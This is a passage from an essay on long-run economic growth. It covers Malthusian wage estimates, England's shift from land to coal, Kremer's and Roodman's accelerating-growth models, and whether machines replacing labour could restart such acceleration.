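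The Black Death, which reached England in 1348, shows the model working in reverse. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates that the plague cut the English population by 32%. The amount of land did not change, so each survivor had more of it to work. If $\alpha$ was 0.70, the wage should have risen by a factor of $(1/0.68)^{0.70}$, or about 31%.

They get the figure of 0.70 from the plague by dividing the change in log wages between the 1340s and the 1360s by the change in log population. They skip the 1350s because the Statute of Labourers of 1351 was meant to hold wages at their pre-plague level. They assume that nothing else had a similarly large effect on wages in those twenty years, which seems reasonable.

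The fit is looser over a longer period. Repeated plagues roughly halved the population between 1300 and 1450, which at $\alpha = 0.70$ should have raised wages by about 62%, but the daily wage rose by 161% between 1270 and 1440. Much of the gap disappears if people also worked fewer days. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate that yearly income rose only 70%, which implies that people worked about a third fewer days and that the supply of labour fell much more than the population.

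The population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630 England had almost exactly the same population and real wage as in 1300. If productivity had grown in between, the same number of people on the same land would have earned more.

### Coal in place of plants

Wrigley offered an explanation, missing from the model, of why land mattered so much. Before industrialisation, people depended on plants for nearly everything, an arrangement he called the organic economy. Land supplied food, wool, leather and timber. Human and animal muscles, fuelled by food and fodder, supplied most of the mechanical power. Even metals depended on land, because smelting them took wood or charcoal. All this energy came originally from sunlight, as Cambridge's population-history group explains (Campop 2024). Plants capture less than 0.5% of that sunlight, Wrigley notes in his VoxEU column.

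In *The Path to Sustained Growth*, Wrigley estimated that all the plants in England and Wales might have yielded as much energy each year as 56 million tons of coal, though he thought the practical limit was far lower. By the 1850s, people there were burning about 56 million tons of coal a year. The blog post *From wood to fossil fueled civilizations* quotes Wrigley's estimate that matching the heat from a million tons of coal would have taken 2 million acres of woodland. At that rate, replacing the coal burned each year in the 1850s would have taken about 115 million acres, roughly three times the area of England and Wales.

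Coal replaced land as a source of energy gradually. It was easy to use under salt pans and dye vats, where the vessel kept the fumes away from the product. Heating houses with it required better chimneys. Learning to make iron with it took many decades of trial and error, because impurities in the coal spoiled the metal. Until the steam engine, coal supplied only heat, and mechanical work still depended mostly on muscle.

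The change therefore began long before the steam engine. *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* uses Wrigley's data to show that coal overtook firewood in the early seventeenth century, and attributes this to the demand for heat. Wrigley also thought that historians had spent too much effort on how growth began and too little on why it continued when earlier growth had stopped. His account of coal mainly addresses the second question.

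### English productivity from 1250 to 1870

Bouscasse and colleagues use the Malthusian model to measure productivity. Given wages, population and $\alpha$, the only unknown in the wage equation is productivity, $A$. If wages are higher than expected for the number of people on the land, productivity must have risen.

They use Clark's wage series for unskilled building workers. Their population figures from 1540 onward come from Wrigley and his colleagues. For earlier years, they use Clark's evidence from manorial records and from penny payments, a kind of head tax. They could not use his finished population series for those years because he constructed it using an assumption about productivity, and their own productivity estimates would have reflected that assumption.

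They estimate three versions of the model, with these results for productivity growth per decade:

| Version | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital, fixed dependence on land | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With capital, dependence on land falling after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

The preferred estimate in *When Did Growth Begin?* is the last version, in which productivity grew about 2% a decade in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries (95% range 1–4%) and about 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860 (3–8%). An earlier draft of the paper put the two rates at 3% and 6%, and the published model also gives these figures if it allows for changes in days worked. The results barely change with other wage series or with Broadberry and colleagues' population figures.

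The date of 1600 is less certain than the paper's abstract suggests. It is the most likely decade in every version of the model, but the simplest version gives a 27% chance that growth began in 1680 or later. That would place it around or after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which many economists credit with starting growth by securing property rights. Bouscasse and colleagues favour earlier causes, among them the Reformation, printing and overseas trade. If they are right, English growth had already begun for other reasons when coal and steam lifted the land constraint.

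### How rents reveal land's falling importance

The drop from 16% to 5% in the table comes entirely from letting $\alpha$ change, and the evidence for that change is the price of land. If each input earns what its last unit adds to output, total rent and total wages stand in the ratio

$$\frac{\text{rents}}{\text{wages}} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of capital in production and $1-\alpha-\beta$ that of labour. England's population rose from 6 million in 1740 to nearly 20 million in 1860, and its capital stock grew fast too. With $\alpha$ unchanged, all those people and machines would have bid up the rent of the same fields enormously. Rents rose only modestly, so production must have come to depend less on land. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that land's weight fell from 0.54 to 0.29 in the century after 1760, while labour's rose from 0.23 to 0.36 and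 capital's from 0.23 to 0.35.

This accounts for much of the growth because population pulls down income less when land matters less. If capital keeps pace with population, output per head grows at approximately

$$g \approx \mu - \alpha n,$$

where $\mu$ is productivity growth and $n$ population growth. Between 1740 and 1860 the population grew 10.4% a decade. With $\alpha$ at 0.54, that subtracts 5.6 percentage points a decade, and productivity growth of 5% would leave people slightly poorer each decade. At 0.29 it subtracts 3 points and they get richer. English wages did rise after 1800, so a model that holds $\alpha$ at 0.54 can only fit them by assuming very rapid productivity growth.

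Once the exponents change, $A$ is no longer a proper measure of productivity, because its growth depends on whether labour is counted in workers or in thousands of workers. Bouscasse and colleagues instead use a Malmquist index. They compare how much two successive decades' technologies would produce from the same inputs, first with the earlier decade's inputs and then with the later decade's, and take the geometric average of the two comparisons.

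They estimate that about two thirds of what the fixed version counts as productivity growth after 1800 was structural change, meaning the shift away from land. Technology is no less important as a result, because the steam engine was an invention however one classifies its effects. They also say that the label depends on how detailed the model is. The result matters for premise 2 because it attributes much of the acceleration to the removal of one constraint, without requiring a great surge in inventiveness across the economy.

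The weak point is the size of $\alpha$ in 1760. Taken literally, weights of 0.54 for land and 0.23 for labour mean that landowners collected more than twice as much as all workers together. Robert Allen estimates that land received about 22% of income in 1770 and labour 68%.

Bouscasse and colleagues know that their estimate is high. They infer it from how steeply wages fell as population rose, but wages also fall more steeply if labour is a poor substitute for land. Correcting for this with a plausible elasticity of substitution would lower their first estimate of 0.70 to a land share of 0.46, still about twice Allen's 0.22. Both sides agree that land's share roughly halved by 1860. But if it started at 0.22, population growth was much less of a drag, and the shift away from land explains less of the acceleration.

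The estimates may also err in the other direction. The model holds $\alpha$ constant before 1760 because suitable rent and capital data start only then. Any relief from the land constraint that coal brought in the seventeenth century would therefore appear in the table as productivity growth, so land may have had more to do with the early growth than the estimates suggest.

The shift also changed how far wages could rise. In this model a steady rate of productivity growth eventually leads to a wage of

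$$\ln W = \frac{\mu}{\alpha\gamma} + \text{constant},$$

where $\gamma$ measures how strongly population growth responds to income. The response was weak. Doubling incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, and after a plague it took more than a century for the population to recover half its losses. That weakness makes room for long spells of prosperity in an economy that is still Malthusian, such as the Dutch golden age. With land's weight at its level before industrialisation, productivity growth of 6% a decade would eventually raise wages fourfold. With the weight it had by 1860, the same growth would raise them about eighteenfold, even if richer people had gone on having more children.

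### Why Clark's estimates differ

Clark's productivity series shows England no more productive in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues estimate a gain of 95% between 1500 and 1850. Allen estimated a gain of 162% for farming alone. Clark himself remarked that the swings in his series would be "quite inexplicable" if they were real.

He measures productivity by averaging the growth of wages, rents and the return on capital, each weighted by its share of income. The method is sound, since these can all rise together only if the economy produces more from the same inputs. Bouscasse and colleagues show that his method should give nearly the same answer as theirs, and it does when they apply it to their own data.

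The problem comes mostly from the data, and partly from a choice about how to average the shares. Clark's 2010 series contains a mistake, which he corrected in 2016, that lowers productivity by about a fifth between 1540 and 1550. Rents fall 32% between 1250 and 1500 in his 2010 figures but rise 45% in his 2016 figures, so the medieval rent data are a poor basis for conclusions. Bouscasse and colleagues avoid using rents from before 1760, but as a result they rely more on their model.

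Their estimates also make the break around 1800 gentler than the jump to nearly 1% a year that Clark described.

### Engels' pause

Real wages in Britain lagged far behind output for decades during industrialisation. Economists call this Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, gives these growth rates per year:

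| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

From 1780 to 1840 output per worker rose 46% and the real wage only 12%.

Allen argues that the gains went to the owners of capital because capital was scarce. The new inventions required machines, and industrial towns required houses and roads. Employers could not easily use extra workers instead, because the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital was only about 0.2. The rate of profit therefore rose from about 10% to over 20%, and capital's share of income rose from about 20% to over 40%.

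Workers on average saved nothing, while capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, so the shift in income towards profits paid for more investment. Investment rose from about 6% of output in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. Around the middle of the nineteenth century, the capital stock caught up with what the technology required, and from then on wages grew with output.

Bouscasse and colleagues offer a Malthusian explanation for the pause in wage growth. The population was growing very fast on a fixed amount of land, which held wages down while productivity rose. Wages recovered as land became less important. This explanation does not require a shift of income towards capitalists.

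The two accounts are partly about different decades. In Clark's wage series, which Bouscasse and colleagues use, real wages fall slightly between 1730 and 1800 and then rise sharply. In Allen's series, real wages grow faster than output until 1800 and then stop growing. Allen disputes Clark's price index but still finds a weaker pause in wage growth when he uses Clark's wages.

Allen's explanation also depends on population growth. When he simulates the British economy without it, the pause in wage growth disappears. But in his model the extra people hold wages down mainly because they need equipment and housing, while in Bouscasse and colleagues' model they do so because they need land. Allen's version more easily explains the later decades, because the British population grew as fast after 1860 as before and wages still rose. Bouscasse and colleagues can answer that land had become much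 less important by then.

Allen's model reproduces the timing of the shift from wages to profits. He fitted the model to their shares in 1770 and 1860 but did not build in the timing. His measure of profits is less secure, because he calculates them by subtracting wages and rents from output, so any error in those figures becomes an error in profits, and he has output estimates for only five dates from 1760 to 1860. The evidence for a pause after 1800 is fairly good, and both the shortage of capital and population growth probably contributed to it.

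### Labour in the place of land

The analogy with AI is that labour now limits production as land once did, and that machines could replace labour as coal and steam replaced land. *Explosive growth from substitution* compares the two centuries before 1800, when towns and early industry grew within the limits of the land, to the years from 1970 to 2022, when software grew but the economy still needed people for most tasks. It contrasts industrialisation with the adoption of farming, which, according to the paper, raised productivity just as much but left production as dependent on land as before.

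The essay goes too far in claiming that substitution alone could have produced the growth of the Industrial Revolution. On Bouscasse and colleagues' figures, with no productivity growth and capital only keeping pace with population, output per head would still have fallen by about 3% a decade in 1860. Moving away from land increased the effect of growth in other factors, but those factors still had to grow, as population, capital and productivity did in England. If machines replaced labour, the growth would have to be mainly in the machines themselves, and formal models of full automation start from this point.

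Labour is also harder to replace than land was. Coal replaced land chiefly as a source of energy, and energy is much the same whatever its source. Even so, bringing coal into houses, ironworks and engines took separate inventions, and by 1860 land still had more than half its former weight. People do thousands of different paid tasks, and a machine that can draft contracts cannot necessarily lay pipes. The essay accepts this difficulty and adds that spending may shift towards services such as health care, where people remain necessary.

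The essay argues that AI can free the economy from the labour constraint only if AI services, including those of robots, come to make up most of the economy and their whole supply chain needs few workers. Coal could relieve the shortage of land because a mine takes up very little of it. By contrast, an AI system that replaced office workers but depended on many chip engineers, builders and electricians would shift the labour shortage to those jobs. The essay's author knew of no serious estimate of how much labour this supply chain uses.

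Economists could look for the change as Bouscasse and colleagues did for land, by checking whether payments to labour fall behind output. According to the essay, labour's share of income has not fallen much so far in the 2020s. This is evidence against the idea that machines have already replaced labour on a large scale, but it is weak evidence about the next decade. While labour and capital are poor substitutes, as in Allen's account of Britain, a growing stock of machines can raise labour's share, until machines can do the work by themselves.

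The analogy is weakest on wages. The Industrial Revolution made labour more valuable by replacing land, and labour's weight in production rose by more than half. If machine intelligence replaced labour, it would reduce the weight of the input from which most people earn their living.

Workers would not necessarily become poorer if their share of income fell. Real rents rose slowly in the century after 1760 even as land's share of income fell, because output grew so much. If labour's share fell from 60% to 30%, average wages would hold steady as long as output per worker doubled. But landowners still had a market in food production, where coal could not replace land. Workers would similarly need work that people want and machines cannot do as cheaply.

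Allen's account of how the pause ended gives another reason for caution. He argues that wages caught up because investors built more machines, which needed workers. If machines could do the work alone, further investment would increase competition for jobs and would no longer raise wages.

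## Population, ideas and accelerating growth

England's shift away from land explains why population growth stopped lowering wages, but not why productivity was growing. A second candidate for premise 2, the feedback between population and ideas, offers an explanation for that growth.

The theory depends on ideas being nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't prevent anyone else from using it. Any number of farmers can use the same crop rotation, though two cannot both plough the same strip of land. Inventing a better plough takes the same effort whether a thousand people or a million will use it, so a larger population benefits more from each invention. It also contains more potential inventors. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) builds a model of world history on this reasoning.

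### From two assumptions to hyperbolic growth

His first assumption is Malthusian. Keep the production function from the wage equation, with the amount of land fixed and set to one, so that output is $Y = AL^{1-\alpha}$ and income per head is

$$y = A L^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $A$ is technology, $L$ population and $\alpha$ the weight of land. Population grows when income is above some level $\bar y$ and shrinks when it is below. Kremer lets this happen at once, so income always equals $\bar y$ and technology alone determines how many people there are:

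$$L = \left(\frac{A}{\bar y}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

This is the usual Malthusian result, which *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) examines. If $\alpha$ is one third, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

The second assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Technology then grows at a rate proportional to population, where $g$ is research productivity per person:

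$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = gL.$$

By the first assumption, population grows $1/\alpha$ times as fast as technology. Putting the two together gives

$$\frac{\dot L}{L} = \frac{g}{\alpha}\,L.$$

So population growth is proportional to population. This is the hyperbolic equation with $c = 2$, and its solution from a starting population $L_0$ is

$$L(t) = \frac{L_0}{1 - (g/\alpha)L_0 t}.$$

The denominator reaches zero after $\alpha/(gL_0)$ years, which is one divided by the initial growth rate. For a population initially growing 1% a year, that is 100 years. Since income per head is constant, total output grows at the same rate as population.

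An obvious objection is that China and India had the most people but did not industrialise first. Kremer replies that ideas travel, so the relevant population is everyone who shares them. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but could use inventions made by at least as many. He adds that research productivity may depend on income and institutions, so a populous, poor country could produce fewer ideas than a small, rich one. Over thousands of years, with income per head roughly constant, such differences should matter less than population growth. This is reasonable for the world as a whole, but it means the theory does little to explain why the acceleration happened in Britain.

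### When ideas get harder to find

The second assumption is generous. It implies that a fixed number of people can raise technology by the same percentage every year forever, however much is already known. Charles Jones, a growth economist, proposed a more general version, which Kremer adopts:

$$\dot A = g L^{\psi} A^{\phi}.$$

The exponent $\psi$ describes how research output depends on the number of people. It is below one if they duplicate each other's work and above one if they help each other. The exponent $\phi$ describes how existing knowledge affects new research. The simple model has $\phi = 1$. At $\phi = 0$, the same number of people adds the same absolute amount of knowledge each year, so the percentage growth rate falls. Below zero, even the absolute amount shrinks as knowledge accumulates.

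Combining this with Malthusian population gives

$$\frac{\dot L}{L} \propto L^{\,\psi - \alpha(1-\phi)},$$

so growth keeps accelerating as long as

$$\psi > \alpha(1-\phi).$$

Ideas can get harder to find without stopping the acceleration, because each improvement in technology also supports more people to look for them. If $\alpha$ is one third, $\psi = 1$ and $\phi = 0$, the population growth rate is proportional to $L^{2/3}$, so it still rises without limit, but more slowly. If the two sides of the inequality are equal, growth is exponential, and if the inequality is reversed, growth slows down.

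How much harder ideas can get therefore depends on how much land matters. With $\psi = 1$:

| Weight of land, $\alpha$ | Acceleration survives if $\phi$ exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | −9 |
| 0.22 (Allen, 1770) | −3.5 |
| 0.33 | −2 |
| 0.54 (Bouscasse and colleagues, 1760) | −0.9 |

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, converts an estimate from American research since 1930 into these terms, which gives a $\phi$ of about −2.1. At that value, growth would still accelerate with Allen's weight for land, but not with Bouscasse and colleagues'. Modern research may be a poor guide to medieval invention, though, so this mainly shows that the condition for acceleration may not hold.

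The population record would also fit a model in which technology sped up its own growth and population merely followed, with a $\phi$ of about four and a $\psi$ of zero. Kremer rejects this explanation because any $\phi$ above one makes growth keep accelerating as technology advances. At $\phi = 4$, a doubling of technology, which he thinks happened after the Second World War, would have raised its growth rate eightfold. Income growth rose from about 0.5% to 2% a year over the nineteenth century but did not rise comparably in the twentieth. This is good evidence that acceleration needed more people, or something that could do what people do.

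### The world series and the isolated regions

Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. He regressed the growth rate over each interval on the population at its start. The simple model predicts a straight line through the origin, whereas if technology advanced independently of population, the line would be flat. He found a slope of 0.524 percentage points per billion people, with a standard error of 0.026, and an intercept very close to zero. Applying that line to some of his data gives:

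| Year | Population (millions) | Growth on the fitted line | Growth in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.14% | 0.19% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1600 | 545 | 0.28% | 0 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.47% | 0.58% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 1.58% | 2.02% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 2.33% | 1.81% |

The zero population growth after 1600 reflects the Thirty Years' War and the collapse of the Ming dynasty. No such disaster was holding population down in 1980, so the missed prediction for that year needs a different explanation.

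The fit looks better than the evidence behind it. Most of Kremer's figures come from McEvedy and Jones, whose methods Guinnane strongly criticized. Kremer considered whether a theory of population growth had biased their guesses. He replied that their theory was one of spurts and plateaus, and that filling gaps with steady exponential growth would have biased the data against his own hypothesis. This addresses one kind of bias, but the figures are still guesses. The unweighted regression also depends heavily on the last few points. When Kremer gave more weight to longer intervals, the slope barely moved, to 0.504, but the share of variation explained fell from 92% to 62%. Garfinkel later examined the same issues and was less persuaded.

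A more basic limitation is that if a quantity and its growth rate both rise, a regression of one on the other will usually have a positive slope, whatever the cause. Evidence that more people produced more technology therefore has to come from elsewhere, and Kremer found another source.

When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several inhabited regions. People on each side started with similar technology and then had almost no contact until about 1500. If population drives invention, the larger regions should have pulled ahead. Kremer compared their population densities in 1500, since in a Malthusian world density reflects technology, and calculated what his equation would predict:

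| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | fitted |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | — |

Their technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australia's hunter-gatherers had boomerangs and spear-throwers. The Tasmanians had neither, and had even lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, the smallest of the five, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if technology had nothing to do with population, the chance of this exact ordering would be 1 in 120.

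The model predicts the order of the regions' population densities better than their sizes. Its figure for the Americas is about a sixth of the actual density. It also matches the Old World only if population growth responds about six times as strongly to population as the world series suggests. Kremer attributes part of the mismatch to the assumed starting population. If the world had 10 million people in 10,000 BC instead of 4 million, and sub-Saharan Africa is treated as a separate region, the predicted density for the Americas rises to 0.2.

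The odds of 1 in 120 also hold only if nothing else useful comes with size. A larger land mass has more species to domesticate and more climates in which to try them. The comparison is therefore evidence against the view that technology advances at the same pace everywhere, but with five regions it can't separate the effect of population from the advantages of the land. It is still arguably the best evidence for the feedback before 1500, and nothing else in Kremer's paper bears as directly on cause.

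### Friday 13 November 2026

Three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois had fitted almost the same curve thirty years before Kremer, with no economic model behind it. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot argued in *Science* in 1960 that humans, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and cooperate against nature, so that larger numbers might help them multiply. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and obtained

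$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}},$$

where $t$ is the year. The formula gives infinity at 2026.87, which falls on 13 November 2026, a Friday. They put the margin of error at 5.5 years. The typical gap between curve and data was only 7%, and they calculated that Napoleon's contemporaries could have predicted the date to within 30 years.

The constants imply a growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so each doubling should take about half the remaining time. (The article prints 0.445 of it, which does not follow from its own equations; the correct figure is 0.503.) Working the formula out for the start of each year gives:

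| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth required | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | about 6 | 3.7% | about 1.2% |
| 2020 | 27 | about 7.9 | 14% | under 1% |

The actual populations for 1960 and 1980 come from Kremer, and the 2000 figure is the round number De Long gave in 1998. The 2020 figure is calculated back from the UN's 8.2 billion for 2024.

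For decades the forecast seemed to be doing well. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 piece in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. *End of the world in 2026?* says that population diverged from the curve around 2000. But the actual growth rate had diverged from the forecast rate by the mid-1970s. Because population had started above the curve, its level hid the failure for another twenty years. Anyone watching an accelerating trend should check its growth rate, because the level can look right long after the mechanism behind the trend has stopped.

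In early October 2026 the date is still five weeks away, but the formula is already clearly wrong. It now requires about 1.7 trillion people, and there are about 8.3 billion. Moving the date to 2032 to allow for the margin of error, with the other constants unchanged, still gives 15 billion for 2020, which is far too many.

The claim that population size alone determines population growth, at any level of income, has failed. The formula matched two thousand years of data to within 7%, but nothing in those data indicated that people would choose smaller families, so a close fit is weak evidence by itself. The failure reveals almost nothing about whether more people find more ideas, since technology kept advancing while birth rates fell. It also doesn't rule out accelerating output if something other than population can grow along with output. Kremer's version of the theory already differed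 from the 1960 formula on population growth, which he expected to fall because of rising incomes. He thought the engineers had meant their date as a joke.

### How the feedback broke

In the demographic transition, death rates fall, birth rates follow some decades later, and population grows fast in between. Worldwide, the number of births per woman halved from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in 2015–2020, according to UN figures that Roodman cites. The feedback between population and ideas depends on higher output leading to more people, but after the transition higher output leads to fewer births.

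Kremer shows how the acceleration itself could have brought this about. Drop the assumption that population adjusts at once, and suppose that it can grow by at most $n_{max}$ a year. While technology advances slowly, a small rise in income is enough to make population keep up. Faster progress requires a higher income to produce faster population growth, so income creeps upwards. Eventually technology grows faster than

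$$\alpha\, n_{max},$$

and population cannot keep up at any income. With $\alpha$ at one third and a maximum of 2.1% a year, roughly the peak rate of world population growth in the 1960s, this happens when technology improves by more than 0.7% a year. Income per head then takes off, and at high incomes people have fewer children. On this account the Malthusian economy ended because the feedback had become too fast for human reproduction.

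Richer parents may have fewer children partly because raising children takes time, and parents give up more income for that time when wages are high. Oded Galor and David Weil's "unified growth theory" of 2000 emphasises education. In their model, faster technical change makes schooling more valuable, so parents invest more in each child and have fewer of them. The speed of technical change affects schooling more than the level of technology does. This one mechanism can produce the long stagnation, the take-off and the fall in births, which Kremer's simple model cannot do. Roodman considers the theory perhaps the most comprehensive account of the whole sequence. However, it has more parameters than Kremer's model to fit to sparse historical data.

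In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999, final version 2001), Jones tried to match the history numerically with a model in which both births and ideas respond to the economy. In the simulation, living standards barely rise for thousands of years while technology and population grow, and then they increase dramatically in less than two centuries. Growth takes off even though Jones set $\phi$ at 0.5, which means ideas get harder to find.

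After the break, the same research equation predicts something much tamer. If population grows at a steady rate $n$ for reasons unconnected with output, and $\phi$ is below one, technology settles down to growing at

$$\frac{\psi n}{1-\phi}.$$

With Jones's $\phi$, $\psi = 1$ and population growth of 1%, the rate of technical progress is 2% a year. It stays at 2% only while the number of people looking for ideas keeps growing, and if population growth $n$ falls to zero, technical progress eventually does too. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson argues that the more plausible idea-based models predict the steady growth that rich countries have had since about 1880. The simple model, with $\phi = 1$, fits the record badly because it implies that growth in output per head should have doubled when world population did between 1950 and 1990, and it did not.

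The break came at different times in different places. Davidson's date of 1880 refers to the richest countries. World population growth kept rising until 1968, because death rates in poorer countries fell well before birth rates did. Few of those extra people had the schooling or equipment to do research, so some of the fastest population growth on record probably added little to new technology at the time. This kind of growth accounts for the 1960 curve's last decades of success.

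### Roodman's model with random shocks

Roodman turned from population to gross world product. His preferred series runs from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and combines McEvedy and Jones's population figures with Maddison's incomes, starting from a subsistence income of 400 dollars a year. He assumed income per head moved in step with population between Maddison's few early dates. The ancient part of the series is therefore mostly a population estimate. He gave the oldest observations a third of the weight of modern ones.

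In the informal version of his equation, the growth rate of output $Y$ is

$$sY^{B} + \delta + \varepsilon,$$

where $s$ stands for reinvestment, $\delta$ for depreciation and $\varepsilon$ for random shocks. Everything depends on $B$. At zero, growth is exponential, and at one it is proportional to output, as in Kremer's simple model. Anything above zero gives acceleration. Roodman estimated 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a little under half.

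Roodman's main addition is the shocks. In his model, a plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy and therefore all later growth, whereas earlier work treated such events as errors around a fixed curve. He simulated thousands of alternative histories from the same starting point and plotted twenty of them. In one, output explodes by 3000 BCE, while in others it still has not exploded by 5000 CE.

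He had hoped that randomness would make infinite output merely possible, but it remained almost certain in the model. Starting from 2019, the median date for infinity is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the probability of never reaching it is about 1 in $10^{69}$. That probability describes the equation and is not a forecast. The median is fairly stable when he changes the data. Scaling the early estimates up or down moves it to 2043 or 2050, and starting the data a million years ago, with annual figures after 1950, moves it to 2060. Fitting the model to population alone, however, delays it to 2175, because falling births lower the curve.

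In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman also used the model to test whether industrialisation broke with the past. He fitted it to data up to 1700, simulated the next 120 years and compared the results with actual output in 1820, which was at the 95th percentile. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of the simulations for those years, even though the data used to fit the model by then included the earlier surge. One such result could be chance, but three in a row suggest that nineteenth-century growth was more than the continuation of a smooth curve.

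Since 1960, however, each observation has fallen lower in the predicted range than the one before, and the four since 1990 are all low. The theory that the feedback from output to population has broken easily explains this. Roodman's equation has only one variable, so it does not separate output that supports more people from output that raises consumption per person. It therefore still predicts acceleration after extra output has stopped increasing the population.

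Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite. He takes this prediction as a sign that the equation leaves out something that becomes important as growth speeds up. It might be the time new technology takes to spread, changes in how much people invest, or the energy and natural resources that production uses up. When he added a stock of resources that economic activity depletes, output in the model soared and then collapsed to almost nothing. If growth does explode, he thinks it would most plausibly happen through AI.

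Roodman's argument about the burden of proof is more useful for premise 2. Economists tend to treat steady growth as normal and acceleration as needing explanation. Roodman points out that standard models produce steady growth only because they assume that technology or labour grows at a fixed rate set outside the model. If the growth of every input depends on output, the economy's growth rate almost never stays constant. He is right about the models, but in the actual economy labour, the largest input, has stopped responding to output, so the conventional assumption has been closer to the truth for the past century.

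### Machines in place of children

Roodman illustrates the mechanism with an economy that starts with one unit of each input and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double its labour, capital and skills, which doubles output. If it doubles its technology as well, output quadruples. Investment is then four times as large, so in the next generation each input triples and output rises ninefold, to 36. This acceleration requires labour to grow with output, as the other inputs do, so it stalls once families stop growing as they get richer.

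If machines could do a worker's job, an economy could again turn extra output into extra labour. Davidson argued in a report for Open Philanthropy that this would restore the feedback loop in which more labour produces more ideas and more output. In Kremer's equations, the number of machines would replace population. Population grows in the Malthusian model when income exceeds subsistence, and firms would similarly build more machines when a machine earns more than it costs. There is no obvious counterpart to the demographic transition, since a richer firm has no reason to want fewer profitable machines. Labour could also grow faster than human reproduction allows. World population has never grown much more than 2% a year, and a child takes about twenty years to become a worker.

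The inference is sound, but it depends on the same condition on $\phi$. In the formula, land is now replaced by everything the economy cannot produce more of, including any human work that machines cannot do. If the number of machines counts in research as the number of people did, with $\psi = 1$, and if $\phi$ is about −2.1, as the American estimate suggests, acceleration requires these fixed inputs to have a combined weight below about a third. Wages make up more than half of income in most rich countries, so machines that took over only a quarter of human work would leave that weight well above the threshold.

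## One continuous acceleration or separate jumps

In models where population and ideas feed each other's growth, the Industrial Revolution is the steep end of a curve that had been bending upwards for thousands of years. Economic historians mostly describe a break, and Roodman's own test gives them some support, since nineteenth-century output was repeatedly near the top of the predicted range. The disagreement matters because forecasters can extend a curve, but to guess whether a break will recur they need to know what changed the first time.

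### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson took a position between the two. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the last. The growth rate changes when a new way of growing overtakes the old one.

Hanson started from De Long's preferred series for world output, which includes the fourfold adjustment for new kinds of goods. For years before 10,000 BC, De Long had relied on forty-year-old speculation about population. Hanson replaced it with estimates, based largely on genetic evidence, of about ten thousand people in two million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. The resulting series has 54 data points covering two million years.

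He first fitted a sum of exponential terms, as if separate economies had grown side by side without affecting each other. Four terms match the data with an average error of 1.8%. The best-fitting hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004, has an error of 10%. But one of the four terms, with a doubling time of 58 years, doesn't match any recognisable era. It seems to be there only because a plain sum switches too quickly from farming to industry.

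Hanson therefore tried a form with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which lets the old and new modes help or displace each other:

$$C(x,y) = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}.$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the sizes of the two modes, and $a = 1$ gives the plain sum. The growth rate of the combination is an average of the two modes' growth rates, with a weight on the new mode of

$$w = \frac{y^a}{x^a+y^a}.$$

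When $a$ is large the weight swings over quickly, and when it is small the weight drifts.

| Mode | Doubling time, sum | Became largest | Doubling time, CES | Became largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | — | — |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

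The fitted $a$ is 2.4 for the change to farming, which implies that farming's weight rose from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years. Hanson attributes this fairly sharp change to competition between hunters and farmers for the same land. For industry, $a$ is only 0.094, and industry's weight takes about 430 years to rise by the same amount, from roughly 1805 to 2235. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industry improved farming, so the farming mode faded slowly.

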